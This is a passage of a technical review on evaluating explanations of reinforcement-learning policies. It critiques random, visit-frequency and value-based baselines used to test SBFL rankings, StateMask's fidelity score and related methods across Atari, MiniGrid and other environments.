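| Alien | never | never | never | never |

SBFL recovered 90% of the reward in 19 of the 25 environments, each time with a smaller share of the states than the random ranking needed. Neither ranking reached 90% in Alien, BankHeist, Boxing, ChopperCommand, RoadRunner or YarsRevenge. Both recovered half the reward in all environments except Alien and Boxing, and SBFL again needed a smaller share of the states every time. In ChopperCommand, for example, SBFL needed 23% of the states and the random ranking needed 83%, a large difference that can't be seen in the 90% results.

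The 50% results generally show the size of SBFL's lead better than the 90% results. In eight environments, including Breakout and Riverraid, the random ranking reached 90% of the reward only after every visited state was restored. Even the worst possible ranking would reach 90% at that point, so a result of 100% doesn't show whether a ranking is any better than the worst one. In Riverraid, SBFL seems barely useful at 90% of the reward, where it needed 95% of the states and the random ranking needed 100%, but at 50% of the reward it leads by 47 percentage points.

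In IceHockey, the random ranking never reached 90%, even with every visited state restored, but SBFL reached it with 65% of the list. Either restoring the remaining states made the agent worse, or SBFL was tested on a lucky set of episodes. The curve would not show the later drop in either case.

The MiniGrid results look much like the ten-state example. Suppose each run depends on four decisions, and the agent earns nothing if it loses any of them. A random ranking that keeps a share *r* of the states keeps all four decisions with a probability of about *r*<sup>4</sup>. The agent would then recover half its reward at 84% of the states and 90% of it at 97%. The actual figures were 85% and 99%. Four is only a rough estimate, because MiniGrid rewards also depend on speed, but a handful of essential decisions is enough to explain the random ranking's poor result.

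Pouget and colleagues write that pruned policies perform about as well as the originals while taking the default action in most states, "often 90% of the states". Among the 19 environments where SBFL recovered 90% of the reward, only Breakout reaches that figure. DemonAttack and Pong come closest, with default actions in about 80% of the states, and the median is 60%. Even at half the reward, only CartPole, Berzerk, Breakout and Pong reach 90%. The weaker claim about "most states" holds in 15 of the 19 environments, where the agent took the default action in more than half of the states.

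### Four attempts against one

Taking the best of the four SBFL formulas at each point gives SBFL four attempts and the random ranking only one. In the ten-state example, the best of four random orders needs 6.37 states on average, compared with 8.25 for a single order, so a method with no information could seem to beat chance by nearly two states.

The effect was probably much smaller in the real experiments. Random selections from a long list of states tend to be similar, and Pouget and colleagues report margins of at most seven points on the random ranking's results at the 90% level. The four formulas also use the same counts, so they vary less than four independent draws. Taking the best of four might gain a few points, which is too little to explain a 58-point lead in Pong but enough to cast doubt on a five-point lead in Riverraid. The simplest remedy would be to give the random ranking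 the same advantage by drawing four orders and reporting the best at each point.

### What a win over the random ranking means

SBFL's curve is far better than the random one in nearly every environment, so its order contains information about reward. If the order were unrelated to reward, the two curves would match on average, apart from SBFL's small advantage of having four formulas. This conclusion applies only to the policy, grouping of states and default action tested, and the random ranking has to be rerun whenever one of them changes.

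In CartPole, for instance, SBFL needed 6% of the states to recover half the reward and the random ranking needed 46%, a lead of 40 points. When the default was a random action, they needed 37% and 48%, and the lead fell to 11 points. In MiniGrid the lead also shrank, from 50 points to 29, but because the random ranking improved from 85% of the states to 61% while SBFL hardly changed. This is probably because a random action often turns the agent away from a wall, whereas repeating the previous move would leave it stuck. Part of SBFL's lead in MiniGrid with the original default therefore reflects how badly the agent does when that default replaces a decision it needed.

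Beating a random ranking also doesn't show that the ranking helps anyone understand the policy. Pouget and colleagues accept that a strong claim that it does would need a user study, and instead point to research on programmers using SBFL to find bugs. One study suggested that programmers don't usually work through the ranked list in order, while a later and larger one found that they did substantially better with an SBFL tool, even a mediocre one. This benefit may not carry over to neural networks, because a programmer can confirm a bug by reading and correcting the suspicious line, and a neural network has no such line. Levin and Chockler wrote in 2023 that a user study was still needed.

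### Random references in later work

Among later papers, McNamee and Chockler left the random ranking out of their lava experiments, while Levin and Chockler kept it when they tested their clusters of states. Other researchers moved from ranking states across a whole policy to finding the important time steps, video frames or actions within an episode. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes several of these methods, and Cheng and colleagues cover similar work.

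More recently, *VoxelSBFL* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) applied fault localisation to robot arms controlled by models that take camera images and a written instruction as input. The study divided the space around the arm into small cubes and recorded which cubes the gripper passed through in each run. SBFL formulas then scored each cube by how closely passing through it was associated with failure. The study tested 34 formulas on 96,000 simulated attempts to pick up an object.

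They tested the scores by predicting which new runs would fail, without replacing any of the robot's decisions. The best formulas had an ROC-AUC of 0.704, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. The best of eight measures based on the robot's actions and movements had an ROC-AUC of 0.655. Guessing gives 0.5, so showing that the scores beat chance doesn't require a separate experiment. A restoration curve has no fixed value for chance, so it needs a random ranking for comparison.

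Giving the cubes random scores could still be a useful check. If a run's score is, for example, the highest score of any cube on its path, a long, wandering run will tend to score higher even when the cube scores mean nothing. Failed runs may well be longer, and meaningless scores would then do better than 0.5. The prediction test also supports a weaker claim than a pruned policy does. The gripper may pass through a cube because it has already missed the object. The cube's high score is then a sign of failure, but it doesn't show where the robot should have acted differently.

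### Equal numbers can still be an unfair match

A random ranking keeps the same number of decisions as the ranking under test, but those decisions may differ in other ways that affect the reward. *Learning When to Think* (Salla and Stepputtis, 2026) measured how much this can matter while studying a different question. Its policies can process an observation up to eight times before choosing an action, and they learn when to stop. The experiment tested whether the policies relied on the extra processing where they used it. The researchers cut the decisions with the most processing, roughly the top quarter, to a single pass each, then did the same to a random set of equal size.

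Across nine tasks, cutting processing at the selected decisions lowered the reward by 0.0894 on average, compared with 0.0430 for random decisions. But the cuts also removed more processing from the selected decisions. In a task where a robot picks up a cube, they removed an average of 4.80 passes per selected decision and 2.47 per random one. When Salla and Stepputtis chose random sets that removed the same total amount of processing, the difference in lost reward fell from 0.0463 to 0.0118, so about three quarters of the apparent effect came from the amount of processing removed rather than the choice of decisions.

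The corresponding quantity for a pruned policy is how often the agent uses the decisions that the policy keeps. Suppose the list has 1,000 visited states, and 100 of them account for 90% of the agent's steps. If the pruned policy keeps the top 100 states, a ranking that puts those 100 first restores the original policy on about 90% of the steps, while a random ranking restores it on about 10%. The first ranking would almost certainly recover more reward, even if every decision mattered equally.

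Finer grouping produces more states that come up only once or twice, and a random ranking mostly picks these rare states. This may have helped SBFL in Breakout, where it led the random ranking by 90 percentage points at the 90% level with the standard grouping. With the coarser grouping, SBFL needed 40% of the states and the random ranking needed 85%, which halved the lead to 45 points. A ranking that merely favoured common states would avoid this problem without any information about which decisions matter.

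## Visit frequency and other simple orderings

The simplest way to favour common states is to count them. Pouget and colleagues add up the four counts that SBFL keeps for each state and put the highest totals first:

$$\text{FreqVis}(s) = a_{ep} + a_{ef} + a_{np} + a_{nf}.$$

This visit-frequency ranking uses the same runs and the same list of states as SBFL, but ignores whether a run passed and whether the program replaced the agent's decision. SBFL adds only those two facts to a visit count, so comparing the two rankings shows how much they improve the ranking.

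The total is the number of runs in which a state occurs, regardless of how often it occurs in each run. Suppose state X occurs once in each of 5,000 runs, and state Y occurs 40 times in each of 2,500 runs. Visit frequency ranks X above Y, although the agent spends 100,000 steps in Y and only 5,000 in X. States that occur in every run, such as a fixed starting position, tie for first. The totals also include states that the agent reached only in mutant runs.

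### Counting by states and by steps

Ranking states by visit frequency does well when Pouget and colleagues count the share of states restored, but much worse when they count the share of steps in which the agent follows its original policy. In the earlier example, where 100 of 1,000 states account for 90% of the agent's steps, restoring those 100 states would restore nearly the whole policy. Pouget and colleagues write in their abstract that ranking by visit frequency does not lead to high-performing pruned policies, but their curves support this only for the share of steps. Their tables omit visit frequency, so the size of the difference can only be estimated from the curves.

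A random ranking gives about the same figure either way. Let *f*(*s*) be the share of its steps that the agent spends in state *s*. Each state has a probability *r* of being in the top fraction *r* of a random ranking, so the expected share of steps that follow the original policy is

$$\sum_s r\,f(s) = r\sum_s f(s) = r,$$

however unevenly the agent spreads its steps. In the example with 1,000 states, the standard deviation for a random tenth of the list is about 2.5 points.

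This assumes that every state the agent meets has a rank, and that the agent visits states in the same proportions whichever decisions it keeps. In the published results, the random ranking needed similar shares of states and steps to recover 90% of the reward, with 79% of states and 78% of steps in Pong, and 65% and 69% in CartPole.

At half the reward, the assumption holds less well. On average, the share of steps is about seven percentage points lower than the share of states, and in MiniGrid it is 66% compared with 85%. A pruned agent that walks into a wall and stays there spends many steps on the default action, which would explain the gap in MiniGrid. States without a rank have the same effect. In Boxing, they made up 75% of the states the agent visited in the test, so restoring the whole list probably brought back only about a quarter of the original decisions.

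In DemonAttack, SBFL recovered 90% of the reward by using the original policy in 20% of the states, but those states made up 98% of the agent's steps. The share of steps was higher than the share of states in 17 of the 19 environments where SBFL reached 90% of the reward. SBFL therefore tends to rank common states near the top, much as visit frequency does, and this explains part of its lead over a random ranking when measured by share of states.

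CartPole and Krull are the exceptions. In Krull, SBFL restored 75% of the states but followed the original policy in only 35% of the steps, so it must have favoured rare states. A better baseline in these two environments would rank the rarest states first, which Pouget and colleagues did not test.

They did use visit frequency as a reference when they compared their trained CartPole agent with a weaker one. The two agents disagreed greatly in the most visited tenth of states but agreed on 80% of actions in the top tenth of the SBFL ranking. SBFL clearly found something other than common states. However, a rarest-first ranking might also have produced high agreement, because states in which the pole is about to fall are rare and the right action in them is easy to judge.

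### SBFL's lead when counted by steps

SBFL beat the random ranking in every environment where it recovered the required reward, when the comparison counted states. The table gives the share of steps each ranking needed in some of the same experiments, with repeated actions as the default.

| Environment | SBFL, 90% | Random, 90% | SBFL, 50% | Random, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krull | 35% | 98% | 20% | 57% |
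| CartPole | 22% | 69% | 13% | 47% |
| Pong | 42% | 78% | 33% | 42% |
| Phoenix | 97% | 92% | 50% | 74% |
| Seaquest | 92% | 91% | 55% | 56% |
| StarGunner | 99% | 100% | 71% | 69% |
| DemonAttack | 98% | 99% | 95% | 84% |
| BattleZone | 84% | 84% | 76% | 42% |

At 90% of the reward, SBFL led the random ranking by more than 20 points in five of the 19 environments: MiniGrid, CartPole, Breakout, Krull and Pong. In another five, including BattleZone and DemonAttack, it led by one point or tied, and in Phoenix and Seaquest the random ranking did slightly better. At half the reward, the random ranking needed fewer steps than SBFL in five of 23 environments and the same number in two.

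Some of these reversals could be noise. In Phoenix, the margin of error on the random ranking's figure is seven points, which is larger than the difference. BattleZone's 34-point gap at half the reward is far too large to be noise. Chance is also an unlikely explanation in Assault, BattleZone, DemonAttack and StarGunner, because the random ranking again did better at half the reward in those games when Pouget and colleagues repeated the experiment with random default actions.

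However, the way the curves were built may have made SBFL look worse than it is. Many of its Atari results are exact multiples of ten with no spread, which suggests that the experiments often restored states in blocks of 10%. In BattleZone, SBFL reached both 50% and 90% of the reward at 30% of the states, so the reward must have jumped within a single block. A pruned policy partway through that block might have recovered half the reward with far fewer steps. This affects the random ranking less, because each block of 10% of the states adds only about 10% of the steps. In Breakout, the first 10% of SBFL's ranking already covered 54% of the steps, and smaller fractions might have done just as well.

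Counting by steps also penalises a ranking for restoring decisions that matter often. If a car needs steering at every moment, any good ranking of its decisions will use the original policy in most steps. The count by states measures how long a list someone has to read, while the count by steps measures how often the agent uses the original policy. McNamee and Chockler report both and point out that a ranking can restore many important but rare states while the agent still acts at random most of the time.

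### Matching a random ranking on visit frequency

A fairer control would be a random ranking with the same mix of common and rare states as the ranking under test. Researchers could make one by grouping visited states with similar numbers of visits, then shuffling the states within each group. If the original ranking has a common state in third place, the shuffled ranking has a randomly chosen common state there.

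In the earlier list of 1,000 states, 100 common states cover 90% of the steps. If a method's top 50 contains 40 common states and ten rare ones, it covers about 36% of the steps, while an ordinary random top 50 contains about five common states and covers about 5%. The matched random version draws 40 states from the common 100 and ten from the other 900, so it restores the same number of states and about the same share of steps as the method. If the method still recovers more reward, visit frequency cannot be the reason.

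The groups should be based on the number of steps spent in each state, not the number of runs, which is what FreqVis counts. They should be narrow, because the most common state in a wide group may be many times as common as the rest. Very common states may have no match and would stay where they are. Since restoring decisions changes where the agent goes, researchers would also have to check the shares of steps in the test runs themselves.

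Neither Pouget and colleagues nor McNamee and Chockler used a matched control, and Levin and Chockler did not use one for their clusters. Salla and Stepputtis ran the closest equivalent. They matched random decisions on the amount of processing removed, and most of the apparent effect disappeared.

A ranking that only ties with the matched control may still be useful. A decision the agent makes a hundred times per episode may well matter more in total than one it makes once, and matching removes that part of its importance. The control tests only whether the method can tell which decisions matter among those that are about equally common.

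### Visit frequency in Bowling and Krull

Visit frequency, a plain count of runs, beat SBFL in Bowling and Krull when measured by share of states, as Levin and Chockler's clusters did. It needed fewer states than the clusters in Bowling and about as many as two of the three clustering versions in Krull.

Levin and Chockler expected visit frequency to do well on this measure, and they consider counting by steps fairer. In Bowling, when counted by steps, the version built from failed runs roughly matched visit frequency. It reached 80% of the reward sooner, but visit frequency reached 95% sooner. In Krull, visit frequency did worse, which fits the earlier sign that the important decisions there are in less common states.

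Clustering still has an advantage because it ranks its clusters by almost the same measurement that the test uses. Testing on new episodes would remove any benefit from lucky runs, but not this advantage. Researchers could give visit frequency the same advantage by cutting its ranked list into cluster-sized blocks, running the agent with one block's decisions intact at a time, and reordering the blocks by reward. If visit frequency then scored as well as clustering, the reordering would explain clustering's earlier lead better than the clusters themselves.

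Levin and Chockler recommend trying several ranking methods on each policy and using whichever works best. This is good advice for someone who wants a small policy, but treating the best result as evidence about a ranking method has the same problem as taking the best of four SBFL formulas.

### Orderings from value estimates

Many agents already estimate how much reward each action will bring, and sorting states by these estimates takes no extra runs. The crudest version ranks states by state value, *V*(*s*), with the highest expected return first. This is a poor measure of importance, because an agent one step from its goal may succeed whatever it does. In a game of fixed length with steady rewards, state value also falls as time runs out, so an importance ranking that resembles this one may only be sorting states by when they occur.

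Research on agents that teach other agents has often used the gap between the best and worst action. *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes teachers that can give only a limited number of suggestions.

Under "importance advising", the teacher makes a suggestion whenever the gap between the values of the best and worst actions exceeds a threshold. Under "early advising", it uses all its suggestions in the first states the student meets. Early advising therefore ranks states by order of appearance, a reference ordering that is as easy to compute as visit frequency. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) points out that the best-minus-worst gap is pessimistic, since it assumes the student would otherwise choose the worst action.

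A milder version compares the best action with the average of all actions:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a} Q(s,a),$$

where |*A*| is the number of actions. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018). If the policy always takes the best action, this gap is the expected loss from acting at random once. The three measures can each put a different state first:

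| State | Values of the four actions | State value | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the goal | 10, 10, 10, 9 | 10 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Edge of a cliff | 6, 6, 6, −4 | 6 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Junction with one right turning | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 5 | 3.75 |

The best-minus-average gap should do better on a test that replaces decisions with random actions, and the best-minus-worst gap should do better on a test in which an attacker picks the most harmful action. Beating only the gap less suited to the test is weak evidence for a new method.

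*Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) uses the variance of the action values instead. Grushin and colleagues use an example with 21 actions to show how variance can mislead. In one state, the policy's action earns 100 and the other 20 earn −100. In another, the actions earn −100, −90 and so on up to 100, and the policy again picks the best. On average, a random action earns about 190 less than the policy's action in the first state and 100 less in the second. But the variance is about 1,814 in the first state and 3,667 in the second, so ranking by variance reverses the order.

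All of these measures depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes every gap ten times as large. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) raises this as a problem for comparing the critical states of two agents. Rescaling doesn't change the order of states within a single policy, so a ranking is safer than a fixed threshold.

When an agent has no value estimates, researchers can rank states by the entropy of its policy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over actions. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* treats a state with low entropy as critical because the agent strongly prefers one action there, but reports that action values were more reliable in practice. Entropy also cannot rank states for a deterministic policy, because every state has an entropy of zero.

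*CARL* (2025), a method for training agents on their critical steps, uses the opposite rule. The paper found higher entropy in critical states, which it describes as points where several actions look plausible. Both rules could be right for different agents, because a well-trained agent may be certain in states where mistakes are serious, while an agent still in training may be unsure there. Anyone using entropy as a reference should choose the direction beforehand or report both.

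Pouget and colleagues treat the policy as a black box, which rules out reading value estimates from its network, and they tested no value-based ordering. McNamee and Chockler's causal ranking comes close to being one. Rewards before the random action are the same either way, so for an agent that has reached state *s* at step *t*, the causal effect reduces to

$$C(s,a) = \gamma^t\left[Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a'} Q(s,a')\right].$$

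Apart from the discount, this equals the best-minus-average gap whenever the policy picks the best action. The causal method estimates it from runs instead of taking it from a network. McNamee and Chockler argue that the causal method's scores are more direct and easier to interpret than SBFL's, though the two methods did about equally well in their lava grids. Their results figure has no curve for visit frequency or a random ranking.

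### Measuring the loss from random actions

References such as visit frequency set a minimum that a useful ranking should beat. Researchers can also build references from the other direction, by measuring importance as accurately as possible and checking how close a cheaper method comes. Grushin and colleagues do this by forcing the agent to act at random for *n* steps in a row, starting at step *t*:

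$$c(t,n) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid \text{policy throughout}] - \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid \text{random actions for } n \text{ steps}].$$

They call this loss the "true criticality" of the step. To estimate it, they saved the game at step *t*, played on normally, then reloaded it and replayed with different random actions. They ran at least ten replays for each estimate and continued until the expected error was within 0.2 at 95% confidence. Each replay covered 459 steps, because rewards after that make up only about 1% of the total at a discount factor of 0.99.

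The experiment used two Atari games, Pong and Beamrider, and two training algorithms, APE-X and A3C. For each of the four combinations, Grushin and colleagues took one step from each of 1,000 episodes and tested 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. This required 24,000 estimates and at least 240,000 replays, which took about a week on one desktop machine. Measuring every step of a long episode this way would take a lot of computing time, so the method is better suited to checking a ranking on a sample of steps than to producing a full ranking.

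One test compared the best-minus-worst gap with the loss measured after random actions. The gap was calculated from action values for APE-X and from the logarithms of action probabilities for A3C. Half of the sampled steps were chosen at random, and the other half covered the range of gaps as evenly as possible. The relationship was weak and noisy. In Beamrider with A3C, a single random action did little harm unless the gap was above 5, while 16 random actions caused noticeable losses even at a gap of 1. In Pong with A3C, the loss did not rise steadily with the gap, and the network's outputs seemed to understate the importance of some steps with middling gaps.

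Sampling low-scoring steps matters because many tests leave them out. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023), an earlier two-page paper by the same researchers, criticises tests that disturb the agent only at the highest-scoring steps. Such tests can expose unimportant steps with high scores, but not critical steps with low scores. A restoration curve is better at detecting these critical steps, because a vital decision ranked near the bottom keeps the reward low until late in the curve.

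In Beamrider, the gap just before the ship was destroyed was among the highest 5% of all gaps in 47% of cases for the A3C agent and 22% for APE-X. A random ranking would put that step in its top 5% only 5% of the time, so the gap is informative despite the noise.

Grushin and colleagues suggest that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent roughly half of an agent's errors. This estimate uses the better of the two agents and assumes that a warning one step before destruction leaves enough time to act. They also calculated safety margins, the number of random actions an agent can take before its expected loss is likely to exceed a chosen limit. With the stricter of two limits, the APE-X agent's average margin was 0.99 four steps before destruction and 0.97 over the whole game, so the margin gave no early warning.

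Measured loss can also miss important states. If the policy is about to make a fatal mistake, random actions may do no worse, so the loss is close to zero even though a better decision would have saved the agent. Measuring against the best possible policy would solve this, but finding that policy is often impractical. Replacing the policy's action with the one it rates worst does not solve the problem, because a policy that misjudges a situation may also be wrong about which action is worst.

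### Exact orderings in small problems

With a complete model of the environment, researchers can calculate gaps between actions without replaying anything. Pranger and colleagues score each state by

$$\text{rank}(s,n) = \max_{a,a'}\bigl(e_{\text{opt}}(s,a,n) - e_{\text{opt}}(s,a',n)\bigr),$$

where *e*<sub>opt</sub> is the highest probability of staying safe for *n* steps after a given action. This is the best-minus-worst gap with exact probabilities in place of a network's estimates.

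Pranger and colleagues repeated their comparison of the ranking with random order in a drone-navigation task with 25,517 states. At the lowest level of wind noise, checking a policy took 269 seconds with the ranking and 1,793 seconds in random order, nearly seven times as long. At the highest level, it took 2,422 seconds with the ranking and 4,016 in random order, less than twice as long. Each noise level had its own policy, so either the wind or the policy could account for the smaller advantage.

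They also adapted the method to rewards and tested it on a map of part of Barcelona with 426 states and one-way streets. For one policy, the ranking cut the time from about 37 seconds to 25. For another, which behaved optimally in every state, the method took about ten seconds with or without the ranking. An exact ranking of where decisions could matter therefore doesn't always save time, particularly when the policy has no mistakes to find.

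Model checking gives exact scores for single decisions, but a restoration curve depends on how decisions work together. The only sure way to find the best combination is to try every set of states, which is manageable for about ten states but not many more. Levin and Chockler dismiss this as impractical for finding clusters, but it could still serve as a reference in a deliberately tiny problem.

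There may be no single ranking that matches the best set at every size. Suppose keeping the decision in state X earns 5 points, keeping those in both Y and Z earns 10, and keeping only one of Y or Z earns nothing. The best single state is X, but the best pair is Y and Z, so a ranking that starts with X cannot have the best pair in its top two. The fairest upper reference is therefore the best possible ranking, which researchers can compute from the rewards of all the sets without running the agent again.

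An upper reference also shows how close a method comes to the best possible result. In the earlier example with ten states, three of them vital, a random ranking needs 8.25 states on average to include all three, and a perfect one needs three. A method that needs five has closed 62% of the gap between random and perfect.

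## Critical time steps within an episode

In the ten-state example, every decision is a separate item. Time steps within an episode are harder to separate, because each step usually looks much like the one before. In Pong, the ball takes many frames to reach the agent's paddle. A single random move does little harm during that time, because the agent can correct it in the next frame, but random moves in every frame will probably lose the point. Testing one step at a time would make all of these steps look unimportant, as it did with the three turnings.

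Researchers therefore often test a block of neighbouring steps at once, which limits how much a single episode can show. Even if an explanation ranks all 1,000 steps of an episode, the episode contains only ten non-overlapping blocks of 100 steps.

### The fidelity test

The usual test comes from EDGE (Guo and colleagues, 2021), a method that collects episodes and fits a statistical model relating their steps to the final reward. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adopted the test for its own method.

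The test starts from a recorded episode and a ranking of its steps. The program picks a continuous window of highly ranked steps and replays the recorded actions up to the start of the window. Inside the window the agent acts at random, and afterwards it follows its policy again until the episode ends. The fidelity score compares the change in reward with the length of the window:

$$\text{fidelity} = \log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}} - \log\frac{l}{L},$$

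where *d* is the change in reward, *d*<sub>max</sub> the largest possible change, *l* the length of the window and *L* the length of the episode. EDGE used the opposite sign, and Cheng and colleagues reversed it so that higher scores are better.

If random actions in 10% of the steps change the reward by half of the maximum, the score is log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61, using natural logarithms. A score of zero means the share of the reward that changed equals the share of steps randomised. A random window would score zero only if every step contributed equally to the reward and the losses from individual steps were additive, so zero is not necessarily the chance level.

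### How the score treats window length

The main text of *StateMask* describes a window that contains as many critical steps as possible, with a length that the researcher can set. The supplement instead uses the longest unbroken run among the *K* highest-ranked steps, so two methods with the same *K* can have windows of very different lengths.

Suppose an episode has 200 steps and *K* is 10%, or 20 steps. One method's top 20 steps form a single block, and random actions there change the reward by 50% of the maximum, for a score of log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61. Another method's top steps are scattered, and its longest run of consecutive steps is two. If random actions in those two steps change the reward by 6% of the maximum, the score is log(0.06/0.01) = 1.79. The second method scores higher, although the change in reward is less than an eighth as large.

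The rule therefore tends to penalise smooth rankings. An agent's value estimates change slowly from one step to the next, so a ranking based on them often produces long runs. Cheng and colleagues attribute the low scores of value-based methods to this smoothness, which makes neighbouring steps hard to tell apart. The length of the windows may also explain some of the difference.

The logarithm also causes a problem when a replay leaves the reward unchanged, because the score is then the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. In the paper's version of Pong, an episode ends after one point with a reward of 0 or 1, so a single replay changes the reward by 1 or not at all. The paper reports the average score over 500 episodes, which would be meaningless if even one replay left the reward unchanged. Averaging the reward changes before taking the logarithm would avoid this.

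The score uses the absolute value of *d*, so it also counts improvements as evidence of importance. For example, random actions may turn a loss into a win if they replace a blunder. Counting improvements is reasonable if "critical" means that the agent's action affected the result, but a high score then doesn't show that the agent acted well.

Some of the change in reward may be luck. Suppose an agent has an even chance of winning from the start of the window, whatever it does during the window. A replay will then differ from the original result half the time, so even a window that doesn't matter will change the reward by half the maximum on average. Researchers could measure this effect by replaying the same window with the agent's own policy instead of random actions.

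### How StateMask ranks the steps

StateMask trains a second neural network, the mask network, to determine at each step whether the agent follows its policy or acts at random. The mask network takes the current state as input and outputs the probability of acting at random. A low probability means that the step is important. StateMask needs to observe the states and query the policy for actions, but it doesn't need access to the policy network's internals.

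The aim is to randomise as many steps as possible without changing the expected total reward η:

$$\min_\theta \left|\eta(\pi_\theta^{\text{masked}}) - \eta(\pi)\right|,$$

where θ stands for the mask network's weights and π for the original policy. The masked agent could in principle earn either more or less than the original. Each update therefore tries to raise its reward, but only up to a limit. If the original agent earns 10 and the masked agent earned 7 before the update, the limit is 2 × 10 − 7 = 13. Any new reward between 7 and 13 leaves the gap no larger than it was.

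A network that never randomises any steps would achieve the aim perfectly but explain nothing. Cheng and colleagues rule this out in theory by requiring a minimum share of random steps, and in practice they add a bonus for randomising. But according to their list of settings, the bonus has a weight of zero in five of the ten games. The network may still learn something useful in those games, because it starts out randomising some steps and learns to stop where this hurts performance, though nothing in the training encourages it to randomise more.

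Across the ten games, the masked agent's reward differed from the original by 5.2% on average. The gap ranged from zero in CartPole, one of the games with no bonus, to 15% in DouDizhu, a Chinese card game. These figures are hard to interpret without the share of steps that the network randomised, which the researchers plot for two games. An obvious baseline would be an agent that acts at random equally often, but at randomly chosen steps.

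### StateMask against three rivals

For the fidelity test, Cheng and colleagues used 500 episodes from each agent and set *K* to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the steps. They ran everything three times with different random seeds. StateMask scored highest in all ten games at every value of *K*, and in four further tests with weaker agents. They present the scores in bar charts without printed values.

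The comparison methods were EDGE and two value-based orderings. One of these orderings ranks steps by state value, which is already a weak measure of importance. To treat all the methods alike, the researchers took the absolute value of the scores. In a game that gives a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, this ranks steps highest when the agent is almost certain to win or lose, and lowest when the outcome is most uncertain, because the values there are near zero.

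The other ordering, from LazyMDP, uses the gap between the best and average action values, which should make it a strong competitor in a test with random actions. But the agents in at least four of the games had no action values, so the researchers had to approximate them, and LazyMDP's results depend on how accurate those approximations were.

A related experiment does have printed numbers. The researchers attacked each agent at the steps a method ranked highest and measured the drop in the agent's winning rate in percentage points.

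| Game | Steps attacked | StateMask | EDGE | State value | LazyMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10% | 84.9 | 63.0 | 0.4 | 36.2 |
| Pong | 30% | 86.9 | 71.1 | 70.1 | 62.6 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 10% | 28.4 | 10.5 | 24.6 | 28.3 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 30% | 74.1 | 37.3 | 74.3 | 73.6 |
| StarCraft II | 10% | 83.0 | 70.0 | 77.3 | 72.0 |
| StarCraft II | 30% | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

In Pong, StateMask's lead at 10% is far too large to be noise. In Kick-And-Defend, a simulated penalty shootout, StateMask is level with LazyMDP at 10% and slightly behind state value at 30%, although the researchers write that its attack was the strongest at every setting.

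The StarCraft II results show why the comparison should include randomly chosen steps. Attacking 10% of the steps lowered the agent's score by at least 70 points with any of the four methods, and at 30% all four gave exactly the same result. Attacking random steps might have lowered the score nearly as much. In Pong, attacking the 10% of steps chosen by state value lowered the score by only 0.4 points. Those steps may have been ones where the point was already won, in which case attacking random steps would probably have lowered the score more.

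### Why the control should be a random window

Cheng and colleagues write that random actions in a truly critical window should change the reward more than random actions in any other window of the same length. Comparing the window with randomly placed ones would test this directly, but they include no random window in their main comparison or in the additional fidelity results in the supplement.

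Giving every step a random score, as in a random ranking of states, would be an unfair control here. In a 200-step episode, the longest run among 20 randomly chosen steps is usually only two steps. Under the rule in the supplement, the random ranking would be tested with a two-step window, while a smooth ranking might have a window of 20. The length term alone would give the random ranking an advantage of log 10, or 2.3 points.

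A better control moves the window that the method chose in each episode to a random position, keeping its length. Both windows then have the same *l*, so the difference between their scores depends only on how much random actions in each window changed the reward. If the chosen window scores 0.7 higher, random actions changed the reward about twice as much there as in the random window.

This comparison matters most in fragile environments. If a running robot falls over after any ten random actions, randomizing any ten-step window will destroy nearly all of the reward. In a 100-step episode, all rankings would then score close to log(1/0.1) = 2.3, the highest possible score, even though none of them identified steps that matter more than others.

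Long windows also make a good ranking harder to distinguish from a poor one. The table assumes an episode of 1,000 steps with the most critical window in the middle.

| Window length | Highest possible score | Chance that a random window covers at least half of the most critical one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.30 | 11% |
| 20% | 1.61 | 25% |
| 30% | 1.20 | 43% |
| 40% | 0.92 | 67% |

Percentages of an episode are also hard to apply when episodes are very short. In Tic-Tac-Toe, one of the ten games, the first player makes at most five moves, so 10 to 40% of an episode is between half a move and two moves.

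Another baseline that needs little computation would rank steps by their position in the episode. In the example games that Cheng and colleagues illustrate, StateMask selected only the last move in Tic-Tac-Toe and the last four in Breakthrough, a board game in which players race to the far side. A rule that ranks the latest steps first would have made the same choices. In StarCraft II, StateMask tended to select the opening steps, so the baseline there would rank the earliest steps first.

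### An advantage for methods trained with random actions

StateMask learns from how the reward changes when the agent acts at random, which is also what the fidelity test measures. EDGE and the value-based orderings do not learn from this. The mask network mostly randomises unimportant steps, while the test randomises important ones, but the test is still much closer to StateMask's training than to what the other methods did. Levin and Chockler's clusters of states had a similar advantage.

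If "critical" means that random actions would do harm, this is not an objection, and the test shows that StateMask predicts that harm well. The test is weaker evidence that StateMask identifies critical steps in any broader sense. Adding a random window as a baseline would not resolve this, because the other methods would still have had no training in predicting that harm. A better check would keep the same rankings but change what happens inside the window, for instance by repeating the previous action or handing control to a weaker policy. If StateMask still did better than the other methods, the claim would no longer depend on random actions.

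### RICE and its random explanation

*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) added the missing control. Its method retrains agents that have stopped improving, and uses a simpler version of the mask network that maximises the masked agent's reward plus a small bonus for every randomised step. This version took about 17% less time to train.

The simplification assumes that in every state, a random action is on average no better than the policy's own. The masked agent then cannot beat the original, so there is no need to limit its reward. The assumption is doubtful for weak policies. In Asteroids, random play outscored the agent that Pouget and colleagues trained, which would be very unlikely if random actions were never an improvement. RICE is meant for agents that still make mistakes, and a random action is most likely to help in the states where they make them.

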